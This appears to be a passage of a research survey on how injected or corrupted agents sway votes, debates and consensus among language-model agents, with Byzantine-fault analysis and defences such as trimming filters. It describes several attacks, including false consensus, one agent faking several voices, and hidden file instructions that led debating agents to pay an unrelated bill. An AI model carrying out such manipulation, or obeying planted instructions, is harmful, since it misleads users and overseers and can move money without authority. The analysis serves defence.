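The formula takes a correlation between votes, so these agreement rates can't be used in it directly. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured that correlation for nine models from seven families. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct label was the one chosen by most of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, only slightly more than the 1.96 from five of them.

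A majority vote of nine models was right on 72.0% of Kohli's questions, compared with a predicted 94% for independent models of the same accuracy. The best single model reached 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, but fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

Mixing models from different companies barely helped, since the correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. Changing the prompt made little difference, and step-by-step reasoning raised the average correlation to 0.46. Kohli estimates that human panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same kinds of question, although the estimate comes from sampling ten labels per question and treating the annotators as interchangeable.

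Kohli deliberately used questions of varying difficulty, and people disagreed about many of them. Some of the shared error may come from questions that are hard or ambiguous for everyone. In Kohli's simulation, difficulty accounts for only 6.8% of the shortfall, but the simulation measures difficulty by how much people disagree, so it can miss questions that are easy for people but hard for models. A shared error has the same effect on the outcome of a vote whatever its cause.

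Studies of other tasks found similar or stronger dependence:

| Study | Models and task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *SynthAVE* (2026) | 21 judge configurations, product data | Error correlation 0.36; worth about 2.6 votes |
| *RoPoLL* (2026) | 13 judges, three sets of model answers | Correlations of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.71; at most 2.0 or 1.4 votes |
| *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) | 5 models, classifying software packages | Worth about 1.6 votes |
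| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, 568 forecasts | Error correlation 0.77, against 0.1–0.3 among human forecasters |

The figure of 1.6 probably exaggerates the problem. It is based on how strongly the models' answers correlated, and answers also correlate when models correctly recognise the same packages. The results in *SynthAVE* are also less discouraging for panels than Kohli's, because its panel outperformed every individual judge. But *SynthAVE* does show that copies of a model are poor substitutes for different models. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, and giving a new prompt to a model already in use added little.

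Many of these models are no longer current, but the problem also appears in recent work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4%, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote. An attacker needs the fewest added votes to support such a popular wrong option, because honest models already vote for it by mistake.

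Some pairs of models overlap less than this. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, asking each model every question five times. Among comparisons in which at least one model was wrong, the share in which both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2.1% to 46.5% across four example pairs. Kohli's claim that no panel of current models can exceed about 2.6 effective votes is therefore too general, since the limit depends on which models the panel contains. Designers can look for pairs with little overlap, though the results of Kim and colleagues suggest that such pairs may be harder to find among the most accurate models.

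Most groups of agents are less diverse than these panels because developers typically build every agent in a group on the same model. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, use the term "monoculture collapse" for failures in which agents built on similar models all break down on the same input. Nine honest reviewers that run on one model supply little more than one reviewer's judgement, even if they have different names and instructions.

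### Adding honest agents in response

One way to counter injected votes is to add honest agents. On average, an honest agent with accuracy p adds only 2p − 1 votes to the right answer's lead, because it sometimes votes for the wrong answer. An injected agent always adds a full vote to the wrong answer. Offsetting one injected agent therefore takes about 1.7 honest agents at an accuracy of 0.8 and five at 0.6.

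Offsetting the attacker's votes on average still leaves the odds close to 50/50, so a reliable result takes more honest agents. With nine honest agents and no attack, the wrong option wins 2% of the time. After an attacker adds ten agents, the group needs about thirty honest agents, about twenty-one more than it started with, to bring this chance back down to 3%. If the attacker then adds another ten, the chance rises to 57%, and the defender has to add more honest agents again.

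If the defender recruits new agents through open registration, some may belong to the attacker. When honest agents have an accuracy of 0.8, recruitment eventually makes the group less accurate if more than 37.5% of the newcomers are injected.

Correlation further reduces the benefit a defender gets from adding honest agents. They still add votes that the attacker must outnumber, but they correct few of the errors that the existing agents share. In the earlier model with a correlation of 0.5, nine honest agents choose the wrong option 17.5% of the time when nobody attacks. Adding more honest agents with the same correlation cannot bring this below 16.9%, however many are added.

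An honest vote also costs more than an injected one. An honest agent has to read the material and work through the problem for every decision. If each answer is capped at a fixed number of tokens (the units of text that model providers usually charge for), the defender's maximum bill grows in proportion to the number of agents. An injected agent can vote without examining anything, so a short script that returns a fixed answer may be enough.

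The attacker may also have to pay for accounts or credentials, and if the group tests applicants or tracks their performance, doing work good enough to pass may cost as much as running an honest agent. But where registration is free and nobody checks the agents' work, the attacker can add votes for almost nothing, while the defender pays for every honest vote in every decision.

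## How a false majority changes honest agents' answers

The vote counts so far assume that honest agents vote without seeing anyone else's answer. In a debate, they first read the other agents' answers, including those of the injected agents, and may revise their own. An attacker can then gain votes without adding more agents.

In a silent vote between two options, with n honest agents of which W are wrong, the attacker needs more than n − 2W injected votes. Now suppose that during a discussion S honest agents switch from the right answer to the attacker's, and R switch the other way. The number of honest agents on the attacker's side becomes W + S − R, so an attacker with m injected agents wins when:

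*m* > *n* − 2(*W* + *S* − *R*)

If nine honest agents all start with the right answer, the attacker needs ten votes to win when none of them switch, but only four if three switch to the attacker's answer during discussion. Discussion also corrects errors, which is why designers use it. If it moves more honest agents from wrong to right than from right to wrong, the attacker needs more votes than without discussion.

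The attacker hopes that honest agents will conform by moving towards what most other agents appear to say. *GroupGuard* (2026) describes two ways of exploiting this. In a "false consensus" attack, malicious agents keep endorsing one another and question anyone who disagrees. In "targeted suppression", they attack the credibility of one honest agent, whether or not that agent is right. For both attacks, the malicious agents only need to be able to read and write in the shared conversation.

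### One debate, vote by vote

*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on multi-agent debate, includes logs of several debates among five agents running on GPT-4o. In one, the agents had to name the film ranked first in a table of all-time worldwide box-office takings. The right answer was *Avatar*, but Liu and colleagues had replaced three agents' instructions so that all three backed *Avengers: Endgame*.

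| Step | *Avatar* | *Endgame* | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent answers alone | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Each agent reads the others' answers and responds | 0 | 3 | 2 |

After reading the other answers, the two honest agents searched their documents again. One found *Avatar* and *Titanic* listed as the two highest-grossing films but found no explicit confirmation of the ranking for 2024, and it changed its answer to "inconclusive". The other changed its answer to "ambiguous". An orchestrator, also running on GPT-4o, then read the five responses and chose *Endgame* because a majority had consistently named it.

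Neither honest agent adopted the false answer, but both stopped defending the correct one. The three malicious votes would have won a simple count anyway. This orchestrator could weigh the evidence instead, but after the discussion neither honest agent offered it a firm alternative to the majority's answer. In another run on the same question, the three malicious agents did not agree on a target beforehand. Both honest agents kept *Avatar*, and the orchestrator chose it even though three final reports named *Titanic*.

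Discussion can also lead a majority of honest agents to adopt the minority's wrong answer. In another case, a user asked five agents, none of them malicious, to update an address. An attacker had added text to the file with the new address, telling the agents to look up an unrelated bill, and the bill contained a payment instruction. At first, two agents recommended paying the bill and three did not. After one round of debate, all five recommended paying it, and the orchestrator sent the money. A single agent with access to the same files read the bill and updated the address, but did not pay the bill.

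### How often agents follow their peers

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked volunteers simple questions after actors had all given the same wrong answer, and many volunteers gave that answer too. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, studied this conformity in groups of language models. Cui and Du (2025), whose *MAD-SPEAR* attack exploits conformity, summarise the two main influences on it as the number of rounds of discussion and the number of agents that share an opinion. They also cite evidence that models conform whether or not their first answer was right, and that uncertainty is a central factor.

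An agent that changes its answer during a debate might have done so even without seeing the other agents' answers. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates such changes from conformity. Five GPT-4o agents first independently answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. Each agent then answered the questions that had divided the group again under three conditions: with no information about the others, with the others' choices, and with the others' choices and reasoning.

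Agents changed 37% of their answers when they had no information about the other agents. They changed 47% when they saw the others' choices and 51% when they also saw the others' reasoning. Counting every change as conformity would therefore greatly overstate how often agents conform. Of the answers that stayed the same when agents had no information about the others, 29.3% changed to another agent's answer once the agent saw the others' choices.

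Of the 960 switches that Hao and colleagues counted, 295 went from a right answer to a wrong one, 349 from wrong to right, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. Their counts imply that about 20% of the agents that were initially right and would otherwise have stayed right moved to a wrong answer. If nine honest agents all start right and switch to the attacker's answer at that rate, 1.8 of them switch on average, and the attacker needs six injected agents instead of ten. The 20% rate may well be too high for a typical question, because it comes from questions on which copies of the same model had already disagreed.

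In these groups, which contained no attacker, the corrections slightly outnumbered the new errors, so discussion was not harmful on balance. An attacker shifts that balance by changing what the honest agents see. Hao and colleagues tested this by giving agents four peer answers that they had selected with the answer key:

| Peers with the right answer | Accuracy after seeing them |
|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 5.6% |
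| 1 of 4 | 14.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 61.2% |
| 3 of 4 | 89.2% |

The first two rows both involve a wrong majority of three to one. Replacing the fourth peer's wrong answer with the right one raised accuracy by only 8.4 percentage points, while replacing a second wrong answer added another 47.2 points. A lone honest dissenter therefore gives the others little protection. A group is much safer if it can keep the visible answers evenly split, which is harder when an attacker adds agents.

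### Large groups and blocs that never give way

Each agent in a five-agent debate can read every argument, but in a group of hundreds an agent may see little more than how many others support each option. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) studied that situation with groups of up to 1,000 agents in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*. *Science Advances* published it in August 2026, and ScienceAlert covered it in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026).

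Each agent started with one of two meaningless options, chosen at random. At each step, one agent saw the current choices of all the others and chose again. Nobody told the agents to agree. Let x be the lead of the first option as a share of the group, so that x is 0 when the group is evenly split and 0.5 when 75% support the first option. De Marzo and colleagues found that the probability of choosing the first option was close to:

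*P*(*x*) = ½[tanh(*βx*) + 1]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β, the "majority force", measures how strongly a model follows the group. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random. If β is 2 and 75% of the group support the first option, the agent chooses it 88% of the time. On average, the group settles where x = tanh(βx). For small x, tanh(βx) is about βx, so a small lead grows if β is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

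In tests of models that are now old, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs with groups of 50, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Agents' tendency to follow the majority usually weakened as groups grew, so each model had a group size above which agreement became very unlikely. This limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000.

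*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) re-analysed the result and concluded that these limits come from perception. In its tests, agents always followed a strong majority, such as 75% to 25%, however large the group was. Only narrow majorities became harder to read as the group grew. Agents in a large group may therefore miss a few extra votes from an attacker, but they will notice a lopsided count.

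The same formula gives an estimate of how large a bloc has to be if its members never change their answer. Let the bloc make up a share c of the whole group, and let x now be the lead of the option that the honest agents prefer. The group can settle where:

*x* = (1 − *c*) tanh(*βx*) − *c*

While c, the bloc's share of the group, is small, a group that starts with the honest agents' option well ahead stays that way. Above a threshold, that stable state disappears and almost all the honest agents drift to the bloc's option. The threshold is about 16% when β is 2 and about 28% when β is 3.75, the value De Marzo and colleagues used to match GPT-4 Turbo. Against 100 honest agents that all start on the other side, the attacker would need about 19 injected agents at the lower β and about 40 at the higher one, compared with 101 in a silent vote.

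Models that follow the majority more strongly are harder to sway once they have agreed on an answer, but easier to sway before then. If β is above 1 and the honest agents are still evenly split, even a small bloc of malicious agents can tip a large group, so an attacker does best to act early.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) tested such committed minorities directly in populations of language models that had settled on a convention, and found that a large enough bloc could replace it. The calculation and both sets of experiments concern arbitrary choices. De Marzo and colleagues gave their agents no right answer, no memory and no reasons to weigh, so the agents lost nothing by conforming. The thresholds may apply when agents pick a name or a format, but they don't reliably predict how agents respond to questions they can check for themselves.

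### One agent that looks like several

Cui and Du's attack compromises one existing agent by hiding instructions in material that the agent reads. In each round, that agent sends a message formatted to look like answers from several agents, all supporting the same wrong result. Honest agents that read the transcript mistake the invented answers for those of real members. A program that counts one vote per agent would still record only one vote from the compromised agent, so the attack works by getting honest agents to revise their answers. A program that counts votes from the transcript could also count the invented ones.

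The main experiment used four agents and three rounds. The compromised agent ran on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (trained to work through problems at length before answering), and the others ran on Moonshot's moonshot-v1-32k. Accuracy fell from 100% to 26.67% on one set of arithmetic problems with large numbers, and from 86.67% to 46.67% on questions about logical fallacies. Across two sets of arithmetic problems, the attack produced wrong answers 56.66% of the time, compared with 6.67% for an older attack that tells an agent to keep repeating its last action. The newer attack also more than tripled the amount of text the agents wrote, because the honest agents kept rechecking their work.

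These figures partly reflect the choice of victim, because Cui and Du compromised the strongest agent in the group. Without an attack, four moonshot-v1-32k agents averaged about 60% accuracy in the debate, judging by the 56% improvement that Cui and Du report for the mixed group. Part of the loss therefore comes from losing the one agent that could solve the problems reliably. But accuracy fell to 26.67%, well below 60%, which suggests that the false messages did active harm. When all the agents ran on the same model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, accuracy on the logical fallacies fell from 94% to 78%, which is a fairer estimate of what one compromised agent can do among equals. The samples appear small, since most of the reported percentages are multiples of one-fifteenth.

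It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from numbers. The compromised agent invented two voices, which together with its own did not outnumber the three honest agents. When Cui and Du enlarged the group to six, still with one compromised agent, the attack remained about as effective. They attribute this to the persuasive text around the false answers, which claimed high confidence and status for the invented agents. A false majority may have helped, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the claimed confidence and status.

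### One persuasive agent

Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), in *When collaboration fails*, used no invented voices, only a single adversarial agent that argued coherently and confidently for a wrong answer in a debate. It lowered the group's accuracy by 10–40% and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents or rounds didn't reliably help, and neither did simple warnings in the prompt.

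Having the model write several arguments and keeping the best one made the attack more effective, as did having it retrieve documents to support its case. Both techniques usually improve answers, but here they made flawed arguments look more credible, and retrieval did so even when the documents were poor.

Liu and colleagues report a similar range from an earlier experiment by Amayuelas and colleagues (2024), in which one adversarial agent in a three-agent debate reduced accuracy by 10 to nearly 40 percentage points.

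An adversary can cause a drop of this size by its vote alone, without persuading anyone. Suppose three independent agents, each right 80% of the time, choose between two options. Their majority is right 89.6% of the time. If one of them is replaced by an adversary that always votes for the wrong option, the majority is right only when both of the others are, which happens 64% of the time. That is a loss of about 26 points with no discussion between the agents. The loss is 16 points if each honest agent is right 90% of the time, and 29 points if each is right 60% of the time. The increase in agreement on wrong answers is better evidence of persuasion, because the adversary's vote can lower the majority's accuracy without changing any honest agent's answer.

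### Several members working together

Liu and colleagues measured persuasion separately from the final result. They corrupted one, two or three of five GPT-4o agents and counted how often the group wrongly answered a question it had answered correctly without the attack.

| Corrupted agents | Shared wrong answer | Each picks its own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 14.81% | 7.55% |
| 2 of 5 | 16.98% | 11.32% |
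| 3 of 5 | 28.30% | 11.32% |

Coordination helped the attacker, most clearly when three agents colluded. The smaller differences mean little, because the two columns differ by about seven points, or roughly four questions, even when there is only one corrupted agent and it has nobody to coordinate with.

At most 3.26% of the honest agents that began with the right answer switched to a wrong one during the debate. Three colluding agents still won on 28.30% of the questions, mostly because the orchestrator accepted their answer. A simple majority vote would have given them every question, since they held three of the five votes. Extra rounds of debate made little difference, whereas Cui and Du found their own attack more effective after four rounds than after three.

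A switching rate of 3% is far below the 20% that follows from the counts by Hao and colleagues, and several differences could explain the gap. Hao and colleagues looked only at questions that had already divided the group, where agents were probably unsure. Many of the agents in *MADBench* could consult documents, so they did not have to rely only on one another. The measure may also not capture the full effect, since an agent that changes its answer from *Avatar* to "inconclusive" has helped the attacker without adopting the attacker's answer. Liu and colleagues add that better-crafted arguments might persuade more agents, which fits the results of Kraidia and colleagues.

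The three corrupted agents obtained the actions they wanted more easily than the answers they wanted. When they pushed for an unauthorised file to be read, it was read in every test, and an unauthorised change happened in 96%. The attacker did not cause some of those changes, because the orchestrator sometimes saved its answer to a file that nobody had asked for.

Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) also concentrated on actions in *TAMAS*, a benchmark they used to test ten models in teams of four specialised agents. The teams work in education, law, finance, healthcare or news, with ten cases of collusion in each field. An attack succeeds if it makes the team carry out a malicious action, such as using a harmful tool. They conclude that such teams are highly vulnerable to the benchmark's six kinds of attack. But the agents in each team have different jobs and don't vote on a common question,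 so *TAMAS* is evidence about sabotage by insiders more than about false majorities.

### Added agents and corrupted ones

Most of these experiments corrupt agents that already belong to the group:

| Study | Malicious agents | How they enter |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and Du | 1 of 4, or 1 of 6 | Hidden instructions take over a member |
| Liu and colleagues | 1 to 3 of 5 | New instructions replace a member's own |
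| Kavathekar and colleagues | One or more of 4 | Extra instructions alter a member |

Unlike corruption, injection leaves the honest votes in place. Three corrupted agents in a group of five outvote the two remaining honest ones in a simple count. If three malicious agents are instead injected into a group of five honest agents, they lose unless at least one honest agent errs or switches. Results on corruption therefore overstate what the same number of injected agents would achieve.

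Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Among Us*, come closer to injection. They started with five honest versions of Qwen2.5-7B, each specialised in a different subject, and added a sixth model that was malicious. They made the malicious model in four ways: instructing it to misbehave, steering its internal activity, training it on bad answers, and rewarding it for bad answers. They measured the damage on ten tests of safety, reasoning, knowledge, coding and following instructions.

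The damage depended mostly on how the system combined its models. In routing systems, which pick one model to answer each question, average performance fell by up to 21.72% in one design and 34.99% in another. In a debate, the worst average loss was 4.79%. The effect on individual tests was inconsistent. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the debating group scored 65.3% without a malicious model, 61.1% with the one told to misbehave, and 72.6% with the one rewarded for bad answers. Adding one malicious agent to make a group of six poses a modest threat to a debate, and some of these changes in score have little to do with malice.

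Performance fell further as the number of malicious models increased. With five malicious models in the pool, it fell by 88.0% on a safety test, 58.9% on GSM8K and 51.5% on a test of truthfulness. Yang and colleagues also found that malicious models did more harm when they all misbehaved in the same way than when their behaviour varied. This is consistent with *MADBench*, where a shared wrong answer was more effective, although the malicious models in Yang and colleagues' study didn't coordinate on a chosen answer.

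Yang and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy. In one, the models examine one another's answers, and in a debate they vote to exclude suspicious members. In the other, an outside model scores the first answers and disables the models with the lowest scores. The remedies restored 95.31% of the original performance on average, and the second kind did somewhat better. Recovery was lowest on safety, where it averaged about 89% and fell to about 75% in the worst case.

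The recovery figures flatter the remedies a little. On the safety test, debating groups with a remedy scored higher than the original group had scored without any attacker. Removing weak answers evidently helps even when nobody is malicious, so a high score doesn't prove that the system found the intruder. A vote to exclude members also has an obvious flaw if the attacker has injected a majority, because the injected agents can vote the honest ones out. (Later sections take up better ways of detecting coordinated members.)

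### Who hears whom

How far a false answer spreads depends on which agents receive messages from which others. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) compared three arrangements by making some agents produce errors. Accuracy fell by 5.51 points in a hierarchy, where a higher-level agent oversees the others, by 10.54 in a flat group of equals, and by 23.72 in a chain, where each agent passes its work to the next. The paper's explanation is that the agent at the top of a hierarchy sees several versions of the same answer and can notice when one is wrong, whereas an agent in a chain sees only one.

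Later results support the reasoning, but they also show that a hierarchy helps against injected members only as long as the attacker can't corrupt the agent at the top. The routing systems that Yang and colleagues tested also rely on one model's answer at a time, and they were harmed most. In one *MADBench* case, the orchestrator overruled three agents that had false documents because two others had better evidence. But when Liu and colleagues corrupted the orchestrator, the attack succeeded on every question.

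### Do stronger models conform less?

Groups of newer models resist better on questions with a right answer. When Liu and colleagues repeated the attack by three colluding agents with newer models in every role, the share of questions lost fell from 28.30% with GPT-4o to 6.90% with GPT-5 and 3.28% with GPT-6 Astra. These percentages are consistent with about 15, 4 and 2 lost questions.

The gain with the newer models doesn't show that they conform less. Few honest GPT-4o agents had switched their answers, so there was little conformity left to remove. Most of the gain may come from a better orchestrator, which decides whether to accept a majority answer backed by weak evidence. The malicious agents also ran on the newer models, which may lie differently.

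Other findings point in different directions:

- Cui and Du observed that reasoning models trusted their own first answers more than conventional models did, and so resisted the attack better.
- In the experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, more capable models followed the majority *more* strongly, although there was no right answer to defend.
- Hao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when asked to reconsider without seeing any peers, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Two fairly recent models can differ this much in stability alone.
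- *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) found that agents align with more intelligent models as well as with the majority.

Capable models seem to follow others when they have no better evidence, but keep their own answer when they can check it. If so, better models will help most on questions with accessible evidence and least on matters of taste, forecasts and other judgements that nobody can verify at the time. Because more intelligent models have more influence, an attacker also has a reason to run the injected agents on the best model available.

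More capable models also help attackers because they are more likely to stick to their instructions. In the 2024 comparison of structures, faulty agents on older models gradually stopped making the errors they were instructed to make and began following the honest agents' corrections.

### Private first votes

If every agent submits an answer before seeing the others', and the program counts only those answers, no agent can conform. S and R are then both zero, and the attacker again needs more than n − 2W votes. This removes the advantage that discussion gives an attacker, but the injected votes still count.

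Agents that vote without seeing one another's answers cannot correct one another. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, a majority vote on the agents' private first answers was right 76.22% of the time. Letting the agents reconsider privately raised this to 77.35%. A full exchange of answers and reasons did no better, also reaching 77.35%, with 57% more text. However, all five agents were copies of one model and probably had little new information to offer one another. Groups whose members hold different information should lose more accuracy by voting without discussion.

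Agents could instead see one another's answers but be trained or instructed to resist them. Hao and colleagues tried an intervention of this kind that did not depend on which answer was right. It suppressed both harmful and helpful changes of answer, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

Collecting private answers also doesn't help if the system then ignores them. The agents in *MADBench* answered alone first, but the orchestrator received only their final responses. Counting the first answers would have stopped the payment, which three of the five agents initially opposed. It would not have prevented the wrong answer about the film, because the three corrupted agents were a majority from the start.

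Counting private votes also doesn't help when the attacker has tampered with the agents' sources. In another *MADBench* debate, Liu and colleagues planted documents naming the wrong Nobel Prize winner in three agents' collections. The agents' private answers split 3–2 for the wrong name, and no agent changed its answer during the debate. The orchestrator still picked the right name by comparing the sources behind the two answers.

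## What happens when agents must reach agreement

A vote nearly always produces a winner, so an attacker who dislikes the likely result has to outvote it. Some systems instead wait until their agents agree on one value, such as a price, a meeting time or the next entry in a shared record. An attacker can then try *steering* the group to an outcome the attacker has chosen, or *blocking* it from reaching any valid decision. Private voting protects agents from conformity, but it doesn't help here because agents have to see one another's positions to reach agreement.

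### The Byzantine generals

Engineers faced this problem long before language models, in computers whose faulty parts send conflicting information to the other parts. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes it as a story about generals who surround a city and communicate only by messenger. The loyal generals must all follow the same plan, but some generals are traitors. Computer scientists therefore call a participant *Byzantine* if it may behave in any way, including lying and coordinating with others.

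The problem reduces to one commander sending an order to several lieutenants. A solution has to meet two conditions:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

Each general can then take a turn as commander and report his own opinion. All the loyal generals end up with the same list of opinions, and if they apply the same rule to it, such as a majority vote, they reach the same plan.

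A commander and two lieutenants can't guarantee agreement if one of the three may be a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, while Lieutenant 2 claims that the commander told him to retreat. Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 must attack. Since Lieutenant 1 can't tell the cases apart, he must always obey the order he received directly. The same reasoning applies to Lieutenant 2, so a treacherous commander can make them disagree by telling one to attack and the other to retreat.

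Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants passes on the order he received, then follows the majority of the three reports. If one lieutenant lies, the two true reports outvote the false one. If the commander is the traitor, the lieutenants all see the same three reports, so they reach the same conclusion (they retreat if there is no majority).

In general, *n* participants can withstand *f* liars only if:

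*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1

To see why, suppose some method let 3*f* participants withstand *f* liars. Three generals could run that method by each acting as *f* participants, so one traitor would control only *f* of them. This would solve the three-general problem, which has no solution.

The bound assumes that every message arrives, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that participants notice when a message is missing. It no longer applies if messages carry unforgeable signatures, because Lieutenant 2 can't invent an order from the commander. But signatures don't stop injected agents with valid credentials from sending their own false opinions.

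Lamport and colleagues add that a few traitors can change a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither decision could be called bad. That is reasonable when both battle plans are defensible, but not when agents vote on a factual question, because honest agents can split evenly even though one answer is wrong.

### Adding members breaks the bound

A group of ten agents can withstand three liars, since 3 × 3 + 1 = 10. If an attacker adds ten lying agents, the resulting group of twenty can withstand six liars but contains at least ten.

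An attacker can exceed the bound by injecting about half as many agents as there are honest ones. With *h* honest agents and *b* injected ones, the bound requires *h* + *b* ≥ 3*b* + 1, so *b* can be at most (*h* − 1)/2. Ten honest agents can therefore withstand four injected agents but not five. In a silent vote decided by majority, the attacker would need eleven votes to defeat ten honest agents that all voted correctly.

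The bound is useful when someone can set a realistic limit on *f*. The designers of a flight computer know how many processors it has and can estimate how many might fail at once. If anyone can register an agent, an attacker can make *f* as large as they want by registering more agents.

An attacker who exceeds the limit may be able to block decisions without controlling the result. Suppose a protocol accepts a decision once more than two-thirds of its members endorse it, which takes seven endorsements in a group of ten. If the protocol still requires seven after the attacker adds ten agents, those agents can approve anything by themselves. If the threshold rises with membership to fourteen of twenty, the attacker can block any decision but needs support from four honest agents to pass one.

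If the threshold rises in this way, an attacker facing ten honest agents can block agreement with five injected agents, but needs twenty-one to steer the outcome without any honest agents' votes. In general, blocking takes about half as many injected agents as there are honest ones, and steering without honest votes takes about twice as many. Each honest agent that mistakenly backs the attacker's option reduces the number needed for steering by three.

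Malicious agents can also block agreement in protocols that use a leader. In each round, the leader proposes an answer, and if the proposal fails, the group tries again under a new leader. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, point out that several malicious leaders in a row can cause long delays, because each attempt requires slow calls to language models. If ten of twenty members are injected and each round's leader is chosen at random, there is a one in eight chance that the next three leaders are all malicious.

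### Eight honest agents and up to four attackers

These results describe what a well-designed protocol can achieve. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested what language models do when a prompt simply asks them to agree. Each honest agent started with a random number from 0 to 50. In each round, every agent proposed a number with a reason, read the other proposals, and voted to stop or continue. A run ended once two-thirds of all agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The result was valid if every honest agent held the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

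Only 41.6% of 600 runs without an attacker ended in valid agreement, even though the agents had no reason to prefer one number over another. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Both models are small, so the best current models would probably do better.

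Warning the agents about attackers made agreement harder, even when there were no attackers. When the prompt mentioned that Byzantine agents might be present, Qwen3-14B took about twice as long and succeeded in 59.1% of runs, compared with 75.4% when the prompt did not mention them.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents to a group of eight honest ones, which resembles injection because all the honest agents remained. All agents ran on Qwen3-14B, with 25 runs for each number of attackers. Even one attacker sharply reduced the success rate. Most failed runs timed out, and groups rarely stopped on an invalid result.

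Invalid results were rare, but this is weak evidence that the agents resisted steering. The attackers had instructions to prevent agreement but no number to promote. A run also counted as a success if an attacker persuaded the group to adopt a number that one honest agent had started with.

The stopping rule also made blocking easy. With four attackers, a run needed eight stop votes out of twelve to end, so if the attackers all voted to continue, all eight honest agents had to vote to stop. With one attacker, six of the eight honest agents were enough.

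The attackers could not impersonate other agents or use the treacherous commander's trick of sending different messages to different recipients. With up to three attackers, the group was also within the Byzantine bound. The agents therefore failed because they lacked a reliable procedure for agreeing, not because agreement was mathematically impossible.

### A filter for extreme values

Such procedures exist, and *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) added part of one to a similar game. Fifteen honest agents, running on the small model Llama-3.2-3B, tried to agree on a number from 0 to 50. Each saw only the proposals from the previous round. The Byzantine agents coordinated to split the group, some proposing low numbers and others high ones. A trial succeeded if all the honest agents held the same number after a fixed number of rounds.

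The Byzantine bound implies that fifteen honest agents can withstand up to seven attackers, but they did much worse without a filter. With two attackers, they agreed in 20% to 70% of trials, depending on the number of rounds, though each percentage comes from only ten trials. With six attackers, they never agreed in thirty trials.

The filter works as follows:

1. The designer chooses *f*, the largest number of Byzantine agents that the group should withstand.
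2. In each round, a program sorts the proposals an agent has received from smallest to largest.
3. It deletes the *f* smallest and the *f* largest.
4. The agent sees only the remaining proposals and chooses its next number.

For example, suppose seven honest agents propose 20, 22, 23, 24, 25, 27 and 29, while two attackers propose 1 and 49. With *f* set to 2, the filter deletes 1, 20, 29 and 49, leaving 22, 23, 24, 25 and 27. It discards two honest proposals, but every remaining number lies within the range of the honest ones. An attacker's number can remain only if at least *f* proposals lie on each side of it. There are at most *f* − 1 other attackers, so each side includes at least one honest proposal.

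With the filter, the honest agents agreed in close to 100% of trials, even with more than seven attackers. This is consistent with the bound, which means only that some strategy could defeat the group. The filter also worked when *f* was too high. With *f* set to 6, agreement rose from 60% to 100% with no attackers, from 30% to 100% with two, and from 20% to 100% with four. Since the filter helped even without attackers, part of its benefit may come from giving the agents a narrower range of numbers to choose from.

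The attackers in this experiment were easy to filter out because they pushed towards the extremes, which the filter deletes, and hadn't been told about the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker could evade it by proposing numbers within the honest range. The experiment also counted agreement on any number as a success, so it could detect attackers preventing agreement but not influencing which number the group chose. If the attackers had drawn everyone to 29 in the example, the result would have looked like perfect agreement.

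The filter also can't protect a two-option vote packed with injected agents. If the program codes the options as 0 and 1, deleting the same number of votes from each end leaves the winner unchanged. Ten injected votes for 1 still beat nine honest votes for 0. The filter also can't sort options that have no natural order, such as film titles or medical diagnoses. If ten of twenty agents are injected, *f* has to be 10, so the filter deletes ten proposals from each end, leaving none.

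### One attacker among three honest agents

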